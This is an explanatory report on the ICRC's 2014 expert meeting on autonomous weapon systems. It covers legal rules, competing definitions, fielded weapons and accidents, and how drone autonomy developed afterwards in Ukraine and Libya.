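# The ICRC's 2014 expert meeting report on autonomous weapon systems

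## The 2014 meeting, its report and its definition of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has switched it on. In March 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) invited governments and independent specialists to Geneva to discuss these weapons for three days. The fullest record of the discussion is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), a report of about a hundred pages published that November, shortly after diplomats at the United Nations began talks on the same subject.

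The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation, founded in 1863, that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. It initiated the Geneva Conventions and works to promote and strengthen international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. States write this law, and the ICRC interprets it, reminds them of it and sometimes asks them to adopt new rules.

### The legal background

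Most of the legal argument about autonomous weapons concerns three IHL rules on how to attack.

Distinction obliges the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who surrender or are defenceless because of wounds are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, and a school, though civilian, can become a lawful target if the enemy puts it to military use. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are.

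Under the rule of proportionality, a lawful attack may harm civilians, but an attack is forbidden if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The ICRC's staff gave the example of a tank. A number of civilian casualties that may be acceptable if the tank is about to fire may be excessive if it poses no immediate threat. Proportionality is assessed on the information reasonably available to the attacker at the time, regardless of the outcome.

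The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it turns out to be indiscriminate or disproportionate.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions separately requires a legal review before a weapon is used. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some states outside the protocol also conduct these reviews, though in 2014 the ICRC knew of only about nine states with a formal procedure. Where no treaty covers a case, the Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers at the 2014 meeting disagreed about whether a weapon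 could fail a review on that ground or whether the clause is only a reminder that other law still applies.

States can negotiate new rules for particular weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that may be excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects. One of its protocols bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In May 2014 they held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, and the ICRC timed its own meeting to come before it.

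### From the 2011 warning to the 2014 report

The ICRC had first raised the subject three years earlier, in about a page of *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2011), a working document for an international Red Cross conference. It distinguished "automated" weapons from "autonomous" ones. Automated weapons, such as sentry guns and certain anti-vehicle mines, detect a particular type of target and then fire or detonate. Autonomous weapons would be able to learn or adapt to changing circumstances. The ICRC wrote that nobody had yet turned such systems into weapons, and urged that the legal, ethical and societal questions be considered before anyone did.

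The follow-up meeting took place from 26 to 28 March 2014. Diplomats, serving officers and military lawyers were among the government experts, who came from 21 states: Algeria, Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several of the countries with the most advanced weapons programmes were therefore represented. Thirteen individual experts also attended, including the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Christof Heyns, the philosopher Peter Asaro, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. The first day dealt with the technology, the second with military usefulness, national policy and law, and the third with ethics.

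Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. The ICRC's account therefore attributes remarks to "one speaker" or "a participant". The agenda in the annex lists the presenters, so readers can identify the speaker where a session had only one, as with Ludovic Righetti on civilian robotics and Mary Cummings on military robotics. Remarks from the floor remain anonymous.

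The ICRC first published a summary, dated 9 May 2014. But in a statement on the eve of the CCW meeting, the ICRC (2014) said the summary would appear the next day, so most delegates probably first saw it as their talks opened. In the summary, the ICRC (2014) promised a more detailed report later that year, and the full volume followed in November.

That volume has three parts, and they do not carry the same authority:

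- **The summary** is the ICRC's own account of the discussion, for which it took sole responsibility. It warned that the points in it "do not necessarily reflect a convergence of views". Where it noted agreement, it meant only a sense of the views among those who spoke.
- **The speakers' papers**, eight of them, give the views of individual experts, each responsible for his own text. They include Arkin on building ethical restraint into lethal robots and Sharkey on human supervision of weapons.
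- **The background paper** is an edited version of a text that the ICRC sent to participants before the meeting. Three staff members drafted it: the science adviser Neil Davison and the lawyers Nathalie Weizmann and Isabel Robinson. It "does not necessarily represent institutional positions of the ICRC".

A statement in the report about what machines will or will not be able to do may be a roboticist's forecast, a staff reading of the literature, or the ICRC's paraphrase of someone at the meeting. It is seldom the ICRC's own position. The background paper acknowledges that its section on weapons relies mainly on American and British sources, because those two countries had published the most.

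### A definition by critical functions

States had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system in 2014, though the background paper quotes several that were in circulation. For the meeting, the ICRC defined them as weapons that can "independently select and attack targets". The autonomy had to be in what the ICRC called the critical functions, which are acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. The definition includes such weapons whether or not a human is watching, but excludes those whose operator selects and attacks every target by remote control.

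Much of the military literature instead graded the autonomy of the whole machine. Remote-controlled systems ranked lowest, followed by automated systems, which act alone but only by fixed rules, and then autonomous systems, which can define their own actions within the bounds of their programming. Davison and his colleagues thought this scale might not be useful for weapons, because one weapon can sit at several points on it at once. The armed drones of 2014 could take off, land, navigate and respond to a lost radio link with little or no help, and finding targets was also partly automatic. The aircraft as a whole therefore looked fairly autonomous, even though a person, often far away, still decided what to strike.

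The legal and moral questions also concern targeting, not functions such as a drone's ability to land itself. Whether an attack can comply with IHL and whether it is acceptable for a machine to use force against people without human involvement both depend on how the weapon finds and strikes its targets.

The drafters' third doubt was about the line between "automated" and "autonomous". Both kinds of weapon select and attack targets within limits that humans have programmed. The only difference the drafters could find was the weapon's degree of "freedom", and nobody had said how much freedom makes a weapon autonomous. The 2014 definition also departs from the ICRC's 2011 position by counting sentry guns that select and fire on targets by themselves as autonomous rather than "automated".

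The drawback of this approach is its breadth. It covers ship-defence guns, missiles that look for a target after launch and shells that sense a vehicle below them, some of which were conceived decades ago. Its boundary is also slightly unclear. The drafters excluded munitions that use laser or satellite guidance to hit one pre-selected target, but conceded in a footnote that a heat-seeking munition may have a crude ability to choose between types of target. The ICRC has nonetheless kept this approach. It put "critical functions" in the title of its second expert meeting, which is recorded in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) still defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This definition does not require artificial intelligence and includes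 even mines.

### The American categories

One speaker in Geneva explained existing weapons using three categories from the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* of 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) says the directive was the first policy on the subject by any country. Paul Scharre, who presented US policy at the meeting, had led the working group that drafted the directive (Scharre 2023, introduction).

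The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets "without further intervention by a human operator", so the human is "out of the loop". The ICRC's example is a type of loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area, searches for a target such as a radar installation and dives onto it.

A *supervised autonomous weapon system*, formally a subcategory of autonomous weapon, also selects and attacks targets itself, but a human "on the loop" can stop it. Defences against incoming missiles and rockets work this way, although the operator has only a short time to override them.

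With a *semi-autonomous weapon system*, the human is "in the loop", meaning the weapon should engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The example is a homing munition that flies to a chosen location and then looks for a programmed type of target, such as tanks.

There is little difference between a munition that searches an area for radars and one that searches an area for tanks, and the directive relies on tactics to distinguish them. It counts a "fire and forget" munition as semi-autonomous if its users' procedures make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, it will find only the targets the operator meant. If the same seeker is sent over a wider area for longer, the munition moves closer to the autonomous category, even though its software hasn't changed.

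Under the directive, commanders could use semi-autonomous weapons for lethal attack. They could use supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but not to select humans as targets. Autonomous weapons without supervision could apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Anything beyond these limits needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding, so the directive banned no category of weapon outright. Its best-known requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre told the meeting that the policy did not define "appropriate" further because the right level may vary with the weapon and the surroundings. The Pentagon replaced the directive in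 January 2023 with a new version, which Human Rights Watch judged not to be radically different in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

### The British definition, and what follows from the choice

The United Kingdom, the only other state with a published policy in 2014, required far more of a system before calling it autonomous. In British doctrine, an automated system follows "a pre-defined set of rules with predictable outcomes", while an autonomous one is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". An autonomous system would perceive its surroundings and decide between courses of action without depending on human oversight. There was a practical reason for this strictness, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) reported that people used "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably and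 that companies advertised systems as autonomous when the military would not call them that.

On this basis, the British speakers promised that the United Kingdom would not permit the "autonomous release of weapons" and that the operation of its weapons would "always be under human control". They explained that, for automated weapons already in service, this control could consist of a human setting the parameters in advance.

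The campaign group Article 36, named after the legal-review provision, later attacked the definition. Its paper *Shifting definitions* (2018) argued that the phrase about higher-level intent made autonomous weapons technologically infeasible for the foreseeable future, and so left the weapons people were worried about outside the discussion. The group did acknowledge that the ministry had become somewhat more flexible by then. The criticism seems fair when applied to the promise, since renouncing a weapon that nobody can build gives up little. It is weaker against the definition itself, which marks a real difference between following rules and interpreting an order.

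The definitions classify the Phalanx differently. This 20 mm gun, in use on ships well before 2014, detects, tracks and fires at incoming threats by itself while a crew member supervises. It is an autonomous weapon system by the ICRC's definition, because its critical functions run without a human, and a supervised autonomous one by the American definition. The British definition makes it an automated system, because it follows rules and does not understand human intent, and the ICRC's own 2011 wording would have led to much the same answer. The United States and the ICRC could therefore cite the Phalanx as evidence that autonomous weapons already existed in 2014, while Britain could deny that it was one. Human Rights Watch had also written in 2013 that "fully autonomous weapons" did not yet exist, though it defined them as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention,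 which is close to what the Phalanx does apart from having a supervisor.

A treaty banning all autonomous weapons would remove the Phalanx from every ship that carries it if it used the ICRC's definition, but would remove nothing from any arsenal if it used the British one. This difference in definitions had already caused some confusion in Geneva. The ICRC recorded that participants' views on the military usefulness of autonomous weapons depended on what they took the term to cover, as some had in mind only "fully autonomous" machines of the future while others included weapons already in service.

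## What the report expected of weapon autonomy

### Weapons in service in 2014

The most autonomous weapons of 2014 were mostly fixed in place. In the ICRC's background paper, Davison, Weizmann and Robinson gave the highest autonomy ranking to the guns and missiles that defend ships and bases. Besides the Phalanx, their examples included Patriot, the American air and missile defence system; Iron Dome, the Israeli system that fires missiles at incoming rockets; and the German MANTIS, which uses 35 mm guns against rockets and mortar shells. Many countries had used such weapons for years.

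Sentry guns guard a site against people. The South Korean SGR-A1 carried a machine gun and a grenade launcher, and apparently had two modes. In the semi-automatic mode, it identified a target and signalled a remote operator, who authorised the attack. In the automatic mode, it selected and attacked targets without an operator's authorisation. The report uses the word "apparently" because manufacturers and armies published little about how these guns worked.

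The clearest case among munitions was the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars. Few others of its kind had come into use, and an American project for swarms of them that would search a wide area together had been cancelled. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still uses Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy-class munitions as its examples of autonomy that armed forces have fielded for decades.

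Drones had multiplied much faster. The United States had around 50 unmanned aircraft in 2001 and around 8,000 in 2013, as well as 12,000 ground robots. These figures include unarmed machines, so they are a count of vehicles that might one day select their own targets, not of vehicles that already did. About 20 countries had armed drones or were working on them, and only a few had fired weapons from them in a conflict. As far as the drafters knew, a person still chose every target. A possible exception was a gun for unmanned boats, whose maker advertised a mode in which the gun selected and attacked targets under supervision.

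The two speakers on existing weapons, Paul Scharre and Dinesh Kumar Yadvendra of India's defence ministry, stressed that armed forces used this autonomy narrowly. The weapons did a few set tasks, such as stopping rockets or striking radars. They attacked mainly vehicles and objects, with sentry guns as the exception, and they worked in simple surroundings such as the open sea or land away from towns.

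### Why armed forces wanted more

The ICRC's report identified three main reasons for the interest in autonomy, and the first was staffing. If software handles the flying and sorts through the video, one person can run several aircraft. Some people argued that this would also give operators more time to think about whether to fire. The report questioned this, since someone in charge of several armed aircraft has to divide their attention. It was also uncertain whether autonomy would save money, and one speaker expected the weapons to be expensive to buy and maintain.

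Another reason for autonomy was the weakness of communications links. A remotely controlled machine depends on a signal that an enemy can jam or fake, and in 2012 researchers diverted a drone with a false GPS signal. Video from thousands of aircraft strains the available bandwidth, and radio works badly underwater and in caves. An autonomous machine could carry on without a link, but the report noted that humans could not oversee it until someone restored the connection.

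The third attraction was speed. Computers react faster than people and process more data, which could be decisive against an incoming missile. According to the report, though, this advantage applied for the time being mostly to simple, repetitive tasks and much less to deciding to select and attack a target.

A participant objected that armed forces could have many of these benefits while people kept remote control of targeting. This is true of the staffing benefits, because software can fly the aircraft while a person picks the target. But remote control depends on a communication link, so it would still be vulnerable to jamming.

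### What stood in the way

The report described automatic target recognition, the software that identifies possible targets from sensor data, as still limited, even at spotting a tank in an open field. One speaker said that people combine several senses when they judge a scene, while a targeting system may have only video and sound. Another replied that machines also have sensors people lack, such as infrared cameras.

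A further obstacle was unpredictability. An autonomous system adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, and engineers can test only a tiny fraction of the situations it could encounter in war. The report concluded that existing methods could verify only the simplest applications, which also cast doubt on whether a legal review could be accurate.

Darren Ansell, an aerospace engineer at the University of Central Lancashire, explained in his paper for the ICRC how mistakes arise in an autonomous weapon, starting with its sensors. A camera may capture more detail than the human eye, but it can fail, and an enemy can deceive it. Software then has to classify what the camera records, for example by comparing the image with thousands of stored ones. The result comes with a level of confidence, such as 90% certainty that the object is a blue car.

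The software combines many such classifications into what computer scientists call beliefs about what is going on. If the fuel level is falling fast, the machine may form the belief that it has a leak, which will be false if the gauge is faulty. Next it makes plans and predicts how well each would work. Ansell compared this to a car's navigation system, which will recommend a bad route if it has no information about roadworks. Finally the software selects a plan, possibly without taking full account of the law or of how the earlier uncertainties have built up.

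Ansell put no figures on this build-up, but a simple calculation, which does not come from the ICRC report, illustrates it. Suppose that sensing, classifying, planning and choosing each go right 90% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all four go right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. With 99% reliability at each step, it rises to about 96%, which still leaves a mistake in roughly one case out of 25. The true figure could be higher or lower because real steps are not independent. For example, fog can spoil both sensing and classifying, and a later check may catch an earlier mistake.

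The usual check was a person who authorised the chosen plan, but this works only while that person has a link to the system. Ansell also said that regulators had no way to certify many of the best classification and planning techniques for flight control or for releasing weapons. These techniques were unpredictable, and some relied on random processes, whereas all the safety-critical software then flying in aircraft was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output.

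### The accidents

Malfunction was the remaining barrier, and the report cited real cases of it. It said that a Patriot system in Iraq shot down "two US fighter jets" in 2003 after mistaking them for rockets, but one of the two aircraft was British. The report's source, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) by the US Army psychologist John Hawley, describes a British Tornado that Patriot misclassified as an anti-radiation missile (a missile that homes in on radars) and a US Navy F/A-18 that it misclassified as a ballistic missile. These two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets that American Patriot units fired on during that phase of the war.

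Three airmen died. The US military found that the Tornado's identification transponder had failed and that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

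People were involved in both Patriot shootdowns but did not prevent them. The report gave two causes from the military's research. One was "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without working out how operators will monitor them. The other was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The think tank CNAS (2017), introducing a later study by Hawley, also described a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Patriot cases are therefore better evidence about the weakness of human supervision than about what a weapon does without it.

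The other fatal accident happened in South Africa in October 2007, when a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a training exercise. According to the ICRC report, the gun was in automatic mode, and it killed 9 soldiers and seriously injured 14. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) says the defence minister told parliament that 15 were injured, and that the gun fired for an eighth of a second just after technicians had finished repairing it. The ICRC's lower figure may come from an early Mail & Guardian story, which counted 14 injured soldiers still under medical care.

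The military inquiry attributed the accident to a broken part between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun, and the South African news site ITWeb reported that investigators had ruled out both software and human negligence. The report acknowledged the mechanical cause but still presented the accident as showing the danger of automating targeting and firing. The accident is weak evidence for that, because the inquiry's finding doesn't concern how the gun selected a target. The report's last example, an armed ground robot called SWORDS, worked by remote control. The US Army sent it to Iraq in 2007 but kept it in fixed positions and apparently never fired it, reportedly because of doubts about its reliability.

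According to the ICRC's summary, Mary Cummings, the speaker on military robotics, said it was already possible to build a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, if the developer or user would accept a high rate of failures and accidents. These barriers therefore applied only to armed forces that wanted a reliable and lawful weapon.

### Seven expectations

Seven expectations about the future can be found in the ICRC's volume, held by different people for different reasons.

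1. Autonomy would spread from fixed weapons to mobile ones. The drafters took this mainly from American and British military documents. Drones and ground robots were taking on more jobs. Letting them fire by themselves was in theory a small step, although the drafters thought it would take a leap in technology. Speakers also knew of new weapons and prototypes, including aircraft that search an area for targets and underwater craft that hunt ships.

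2. Jammed or missing links would push armed forces towards autonomy. This was again the drafters' view. A speaker on military usefulness added that even an unsupervised weapon might be worth having if a mission was critical and communications were down, provided the user was confident that it would do better than people could.

3. Civilian technology would lead, and others would then turn it into weapons. The speaker on military robotics said that the commercial market was driving progress and that arming a commercial system might be relatively easy. The drafters noted that much of the research took place in companies and universities, so access to it was widespread.

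4. Target recognition would stay unreliable in cluttered settings. Noel Sharkey wrote that after decades of research it worked only for things like tanks in the desert and ships at sea. He expected little change in the near to medium term and some improvement after that. Telling civilians from combatants was much harder, and he thought an enemy would soon learn to trick the software into striking the wrong targets.

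5. Armed forces would prefer supervised weapons to fully autonomous ones. One speaker's reason was that armies need systematic control over the use of force. Ludovic Righetti, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, expected the same of robots in general because they lacked judgement. His example was a robotics contest that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had begun in 2013, in which the robots had to climb ladders and use tools but could get help from a remote operator.

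6. Software that could make the judgements IHL requires was unlikely in the foreseeable future. This is the wording of the ICRC's opening highlights. Righetti held a related view, that a machine with human-level reasoning was also unlikely in the foreseeable future.

7. Weapons built for narrow uses would drift into wider ones. A participant called this "function creep", and Christof Heyns warned that users tend to take weapons beyond their specified limits. He pointed to drones, which states had used in places with no link to an armed conflict while relying on the looser targeting rules that apply in war.

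The fourth expectation has less independent support than it may seem. The drafters also questioned whether software would ever make the fine distinctions that IHL demands, but their source for this doubt was a forthcoming article by Sharkey. They had separate sources, including the British defence ministry, for their description of the technology's limits at the time.

Righetti based his forecast on a distinction between technological limits and unsolved scientific problems. Time and money would probably overcome the technological limits, which were computing power and the quality of sensors. But nobody yet knew how to write an algorithm that understands the world as a person does, or how to build a machine that copps with any environment. A chess program could not play another game, and a self-driving car designed for California would probably do worse in Switzerland. Righetti also wrote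 that it was impossible to predict when, or whether, researchers would solve these scientific problems. That is a safer claim than his statement that success was unlikely in the foreseeable future, and the two fit together rather awkwardly.

The ICRC's wording on the sixth point is also inconsistent. The body of the summary says that software capable of IHL judgements "is not possible with current technology", and that some speakers found it hard to imagine it ever would be. The highlights at the front turn this into a general statement that such software is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Someone who read only the highlights would therefore have mistaken some speakers' doubts for the view of the meeting as a whole. The background paper is more cautious and calls it an open question whether such software is even conceivable.

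The second and fifth expectations also conflict. Supervision needs a communications link, so an army that wants supervised weapons but expects jamming has to give up either the supervision or the mission. Even with a working link, supervision may be ineffective. One participant asked how meaningful it could be if the operator had only a very short time to step in.

Sharkey tried to answer this with a scale of five levels of human control. At the first and highest level, a person deliberates about the target before any attack. At the second, a program lists targets for a person to choose from, and at the third, the program selects a target but needs a person's approval. At the fourth, the person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, no person is involved. Sharkey considered the last two unacceptable. The Phalanx seems to belong at the fourth level, but he said in a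 footnote that such weapons may be acceptable against military objects. His objection was evidently strongest where civilians might be nearby.

### Arkin's case for the machines

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that machines might eventually obey IHL better than soldiers do. He called the record of human soldiers dismal. He said that fear, revenge, poor training and unclear orders all lead to war crimes, and that law and training had not ended these crimes.

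A robot does not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure of the target. Its sensors might one day see through the confusion of battle better than people can, and it would feel neither anger nor panic. It could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore information that contradicts what they already believe. According to Arkin, this was probably why the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots serving alongside soldiers could also record and report crimes, and their presence alone might deter some.

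Arkin's laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he described the work as "baby-steps". He thought machines could outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until they could, but considered an outright ban premature.

Several participants replied that remotely operated weapons already offer many of the same advantages. Their operators are not in danger either, and cameras can record what they do. Arkin had partly anticipated this reply by noting that abuses also occurred with drones whose operators were directly in charge.

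Peter Asaro accepted that autonomous weapons might in theory reduce civilian deaths, but said that their supporters also had to show how likely this was. With so few countries formally reviewing new weapons, there was little guarantee that the careful weapons Arkin had in mind would be the ones to spread. Sharkey also objected that a machine would not necessarily do better at a task people do badly, as someone may have given them a job that does not suit human psychology.

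Marco Sassòli agreed with much of Arkin's argument. He wrote that a robot cannot hate, and that it is easier to make an engineer in a peaceful workplace follow the law than a soldier in battle. But he saw a serious difficulty in proportionality. The military advantage of destroying a target changes constantly with the commander's plans and the course of the fighting, so a machine would need continual updates to weigh it against civilian harm. A weapon that had lost its communications link could not receive those updates, and the possibility of losing the link was one of the main reasons armed forces wanted autonomy.

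The participants also disagreed about how well a machine would have to perform. Arkin's test was whether it did better than soldiers. Heyns expected that, in practice, people would hold machines to a significantly higher standard than humans. Another speaker set a stricter standard than any army can guarantee for its soldiers, saying that a weapon would be unlawful unless its users could guarantee that it would comply with IHL in all circumstances.

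## How weapon autonomy developed after 2014

Journalists and manufacturers use "AI weapon" for three different arrangements. With terminal guidance, a person picks the target and software steers the weapon for the last part of its flight. With machine selection, the weapon picks the target itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition. With target recommendation, software proposes targets and people decide whether to attack them, often with an ordinary bomb or shell. Terminal guidance has become common since 2014. Apart from air defences and radar-hunting munitions, weapons that select their own targets are still rare, and the evidence for them is mostly second-hand.

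### From fixed weapons to mobile ones

As expected, autonomy has spread from fixed weapons to mobile ones, but mainly in the air. By 2020 loitering munitions had reached Libya's civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, listed the Israeli Harpy and the Turkish Kargu-2 among the weapons that the country's internationally recognised government had received.

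After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, small drones became the main weapon of the war. According to the French think tank Ifri (2026), drones caused under 10% of casualties at the front in 2022 and 70–80% by 2025, while production rose to millions a year. Mykhailo Fedorov, a recently dismissed Ukrainian defence minister and an enthusiast for robotic warfare, said in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) that Ukrainian drones inflict about 95% of Russian casualties along the front.

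These figures cover drones of every kind, most of which people steered. In March 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS published the most detailed study of the drones' autonomy, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, found that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI enhancements, or about 0.5%. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her estimate that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would be about a million.

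It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that number, but the technology did spread. The military newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on medium-range drones to 2026. *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) reports that Germany agreed in July 2026 to pay for 50,000 Ukrainian drones with targeting software from the American company Auterion. In early September, a defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military reference works, that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia in three months. The source said most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet flies more than 200 km and has an optical system that can detect, track and engage targets by itself. The source did not say how often a person confirmed the target first, so the strikes could have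 used terminal guidance, machine selection of targets or a mixture of the two.

Autonomy has developed more slowly in ground vehicles. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines remotely. Bondar found that Ukrainian companies had hardly explored autonomous navigation for ground vehicles. Self-coordinating swarms did not exist, although Ifri describes coordinated attacks by groups of three to eight drones.

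The ICRC's background paper said that letting mobile machines fire by themselves would require a leap in technology. Ukrainian firms partly achieved this with modest means. They trained small models on small sets of images so that the software could run on cheap chips, and sold it as modules that fit many kinds of drone.

### Jamming

The 2014 report also expected weak or jammed links to push armed forces towards autonomy, and the evidence for this is strong. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that its pilot steers using video from its camera, and early in the war in Ukraine nearly all FPV drones relied on radio. Jammers had once filled a truck, but during 2023 they shrank to between 1 and 30 kg, so that a soldier or an ordinary vehicle could carry one. The Christian Science Monitor reported that, according to a Ukrainian official in 2024, most FPV units were hitting their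 targets 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming.

With terminal guidance, a drone no longer needs its radio link at the end of its flight. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into the target, even if the pilot loses the picture. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot known as Mex said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 km away without this help. Longer-range drones can also navigate without satellite signals. They compare roads, rivers and other features below them with stored satellite pictures, the Ukrainian defence ministry explained in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

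According to Bondar, whose figures are the ones usually cited, autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. This reduces the average number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two, which roughly matches her other finding that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine.

The size of the gain is uncertain, though. Bondar's study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in the answer, and a success can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The earlier hit rate is also uncertain. If a typical unit was already hitting 30–50% of the time, as the official said in 2024, then a rise to the 80% he predicted for AI would make each drone about 1.6 to 2.7 times as effective, rather than the three to four times Bondar gives. Neither set of figures comes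 from a controlled trial. Still, the evidence that jamming lowers hit rates and terminal guidance raises them seems solid, because the accounts of pilots and officials are consistent with what the armies have bought.

From 2024 both sides also countered jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. Nobody can jam the cable, and it gives off no radio signal to detect. It makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and its length limits the drone's range. Russian models usually fly 10–25 km, although Ifri cites reports of 50 km and more. Jamming created a demand for drones that could work without radio, and fibre-optic drones met part of that demand without autonomy, because a person controls them until impact.

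### Commercial technology

The forecast that civilian technology would lead and others would turn it into weapons has held up best. Companies originally built FPV drones for hobby racing. The Chinese Mavic, a consumer camera drone, let Ukrainian troops spot Russian columns 8–10 km away in the spring of 2022, and soldiers soon adapted such drones to drop small munitions. Ukrainian engineers started from open-source computer-vision software and took some of their training images from social media. According to CSIS, operators can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

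The hardware is just as ordinary. Russian drones that Ukrainian investigators examined in 2026 contained the Jetson Orin, a miniature computer from the American chipmaker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) pointed out in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

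Dependence on civilian suppliers also makes the armies vulnerable. Both countries rely on Chinese chips, motors, magnets and batteries, which Chinese export restrictions have made harder to get. Governments may therefore be able to limit how many drones an army can build. They have much less control over the software, since anyone can copy an open-source vision model.

### Recognising targets, and weapons that choose them

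Noel Sharkey expected target recognition to stay unreliable in cluttered settings for some time. The software has since improved at spotting military equipment. In combat it now recognises targets at about 1 km on average, up from 300 m, and at up to 2 km in good conditions. Bondar writes in her summary that the software counters decoys and camouflage, but she later lists camouflaged targets, fast-moving targets and bad weather among the things it handles poorly. Both statements are probably true of different systems at different times.

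None of this settles Sharkey's point, because a hit rate measures how often drones reach what they were aimed at, not whether they were aimed at the right thing. Identifying the right target is much harder in cluttered surroundings. Suppose a program correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. In a desert with ten tanks and one civilian truck, nearly everything it flags will be a tank. On a city road with one military vehicle and 49 civilian ones, the same error rates mean it will flag on average 0.95 military vehicles and 2.45 civilian ones, so more than 70% of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. Neither army has published the real error rates.

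A pilot using terminal guidance can catch such errors before they lead to an attack, but this safeguard is missing when the machine selects the target. There are four cases of machine selection to consider.

The most famous case comes from Libya, where forces of the Tripoli government went on the offensive against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in March 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition. Many newspapers took this to be the first killing by a weapon that had selected its own target.

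The passage establishes less than that. The word "or" leaves open which weapon carried out which attack. The sentence on programming describes what the munition could do, but the panel identified no strike in which a Kargu-2 operated in that mode and did not report that one had killed anybody. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) described deaths as implied by the experts but not certain. However, the "significant casualties" in the panel's next paragraph are losses of Pantsir air-defence systems. The ICRC has since turned the episode into a teaching case, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

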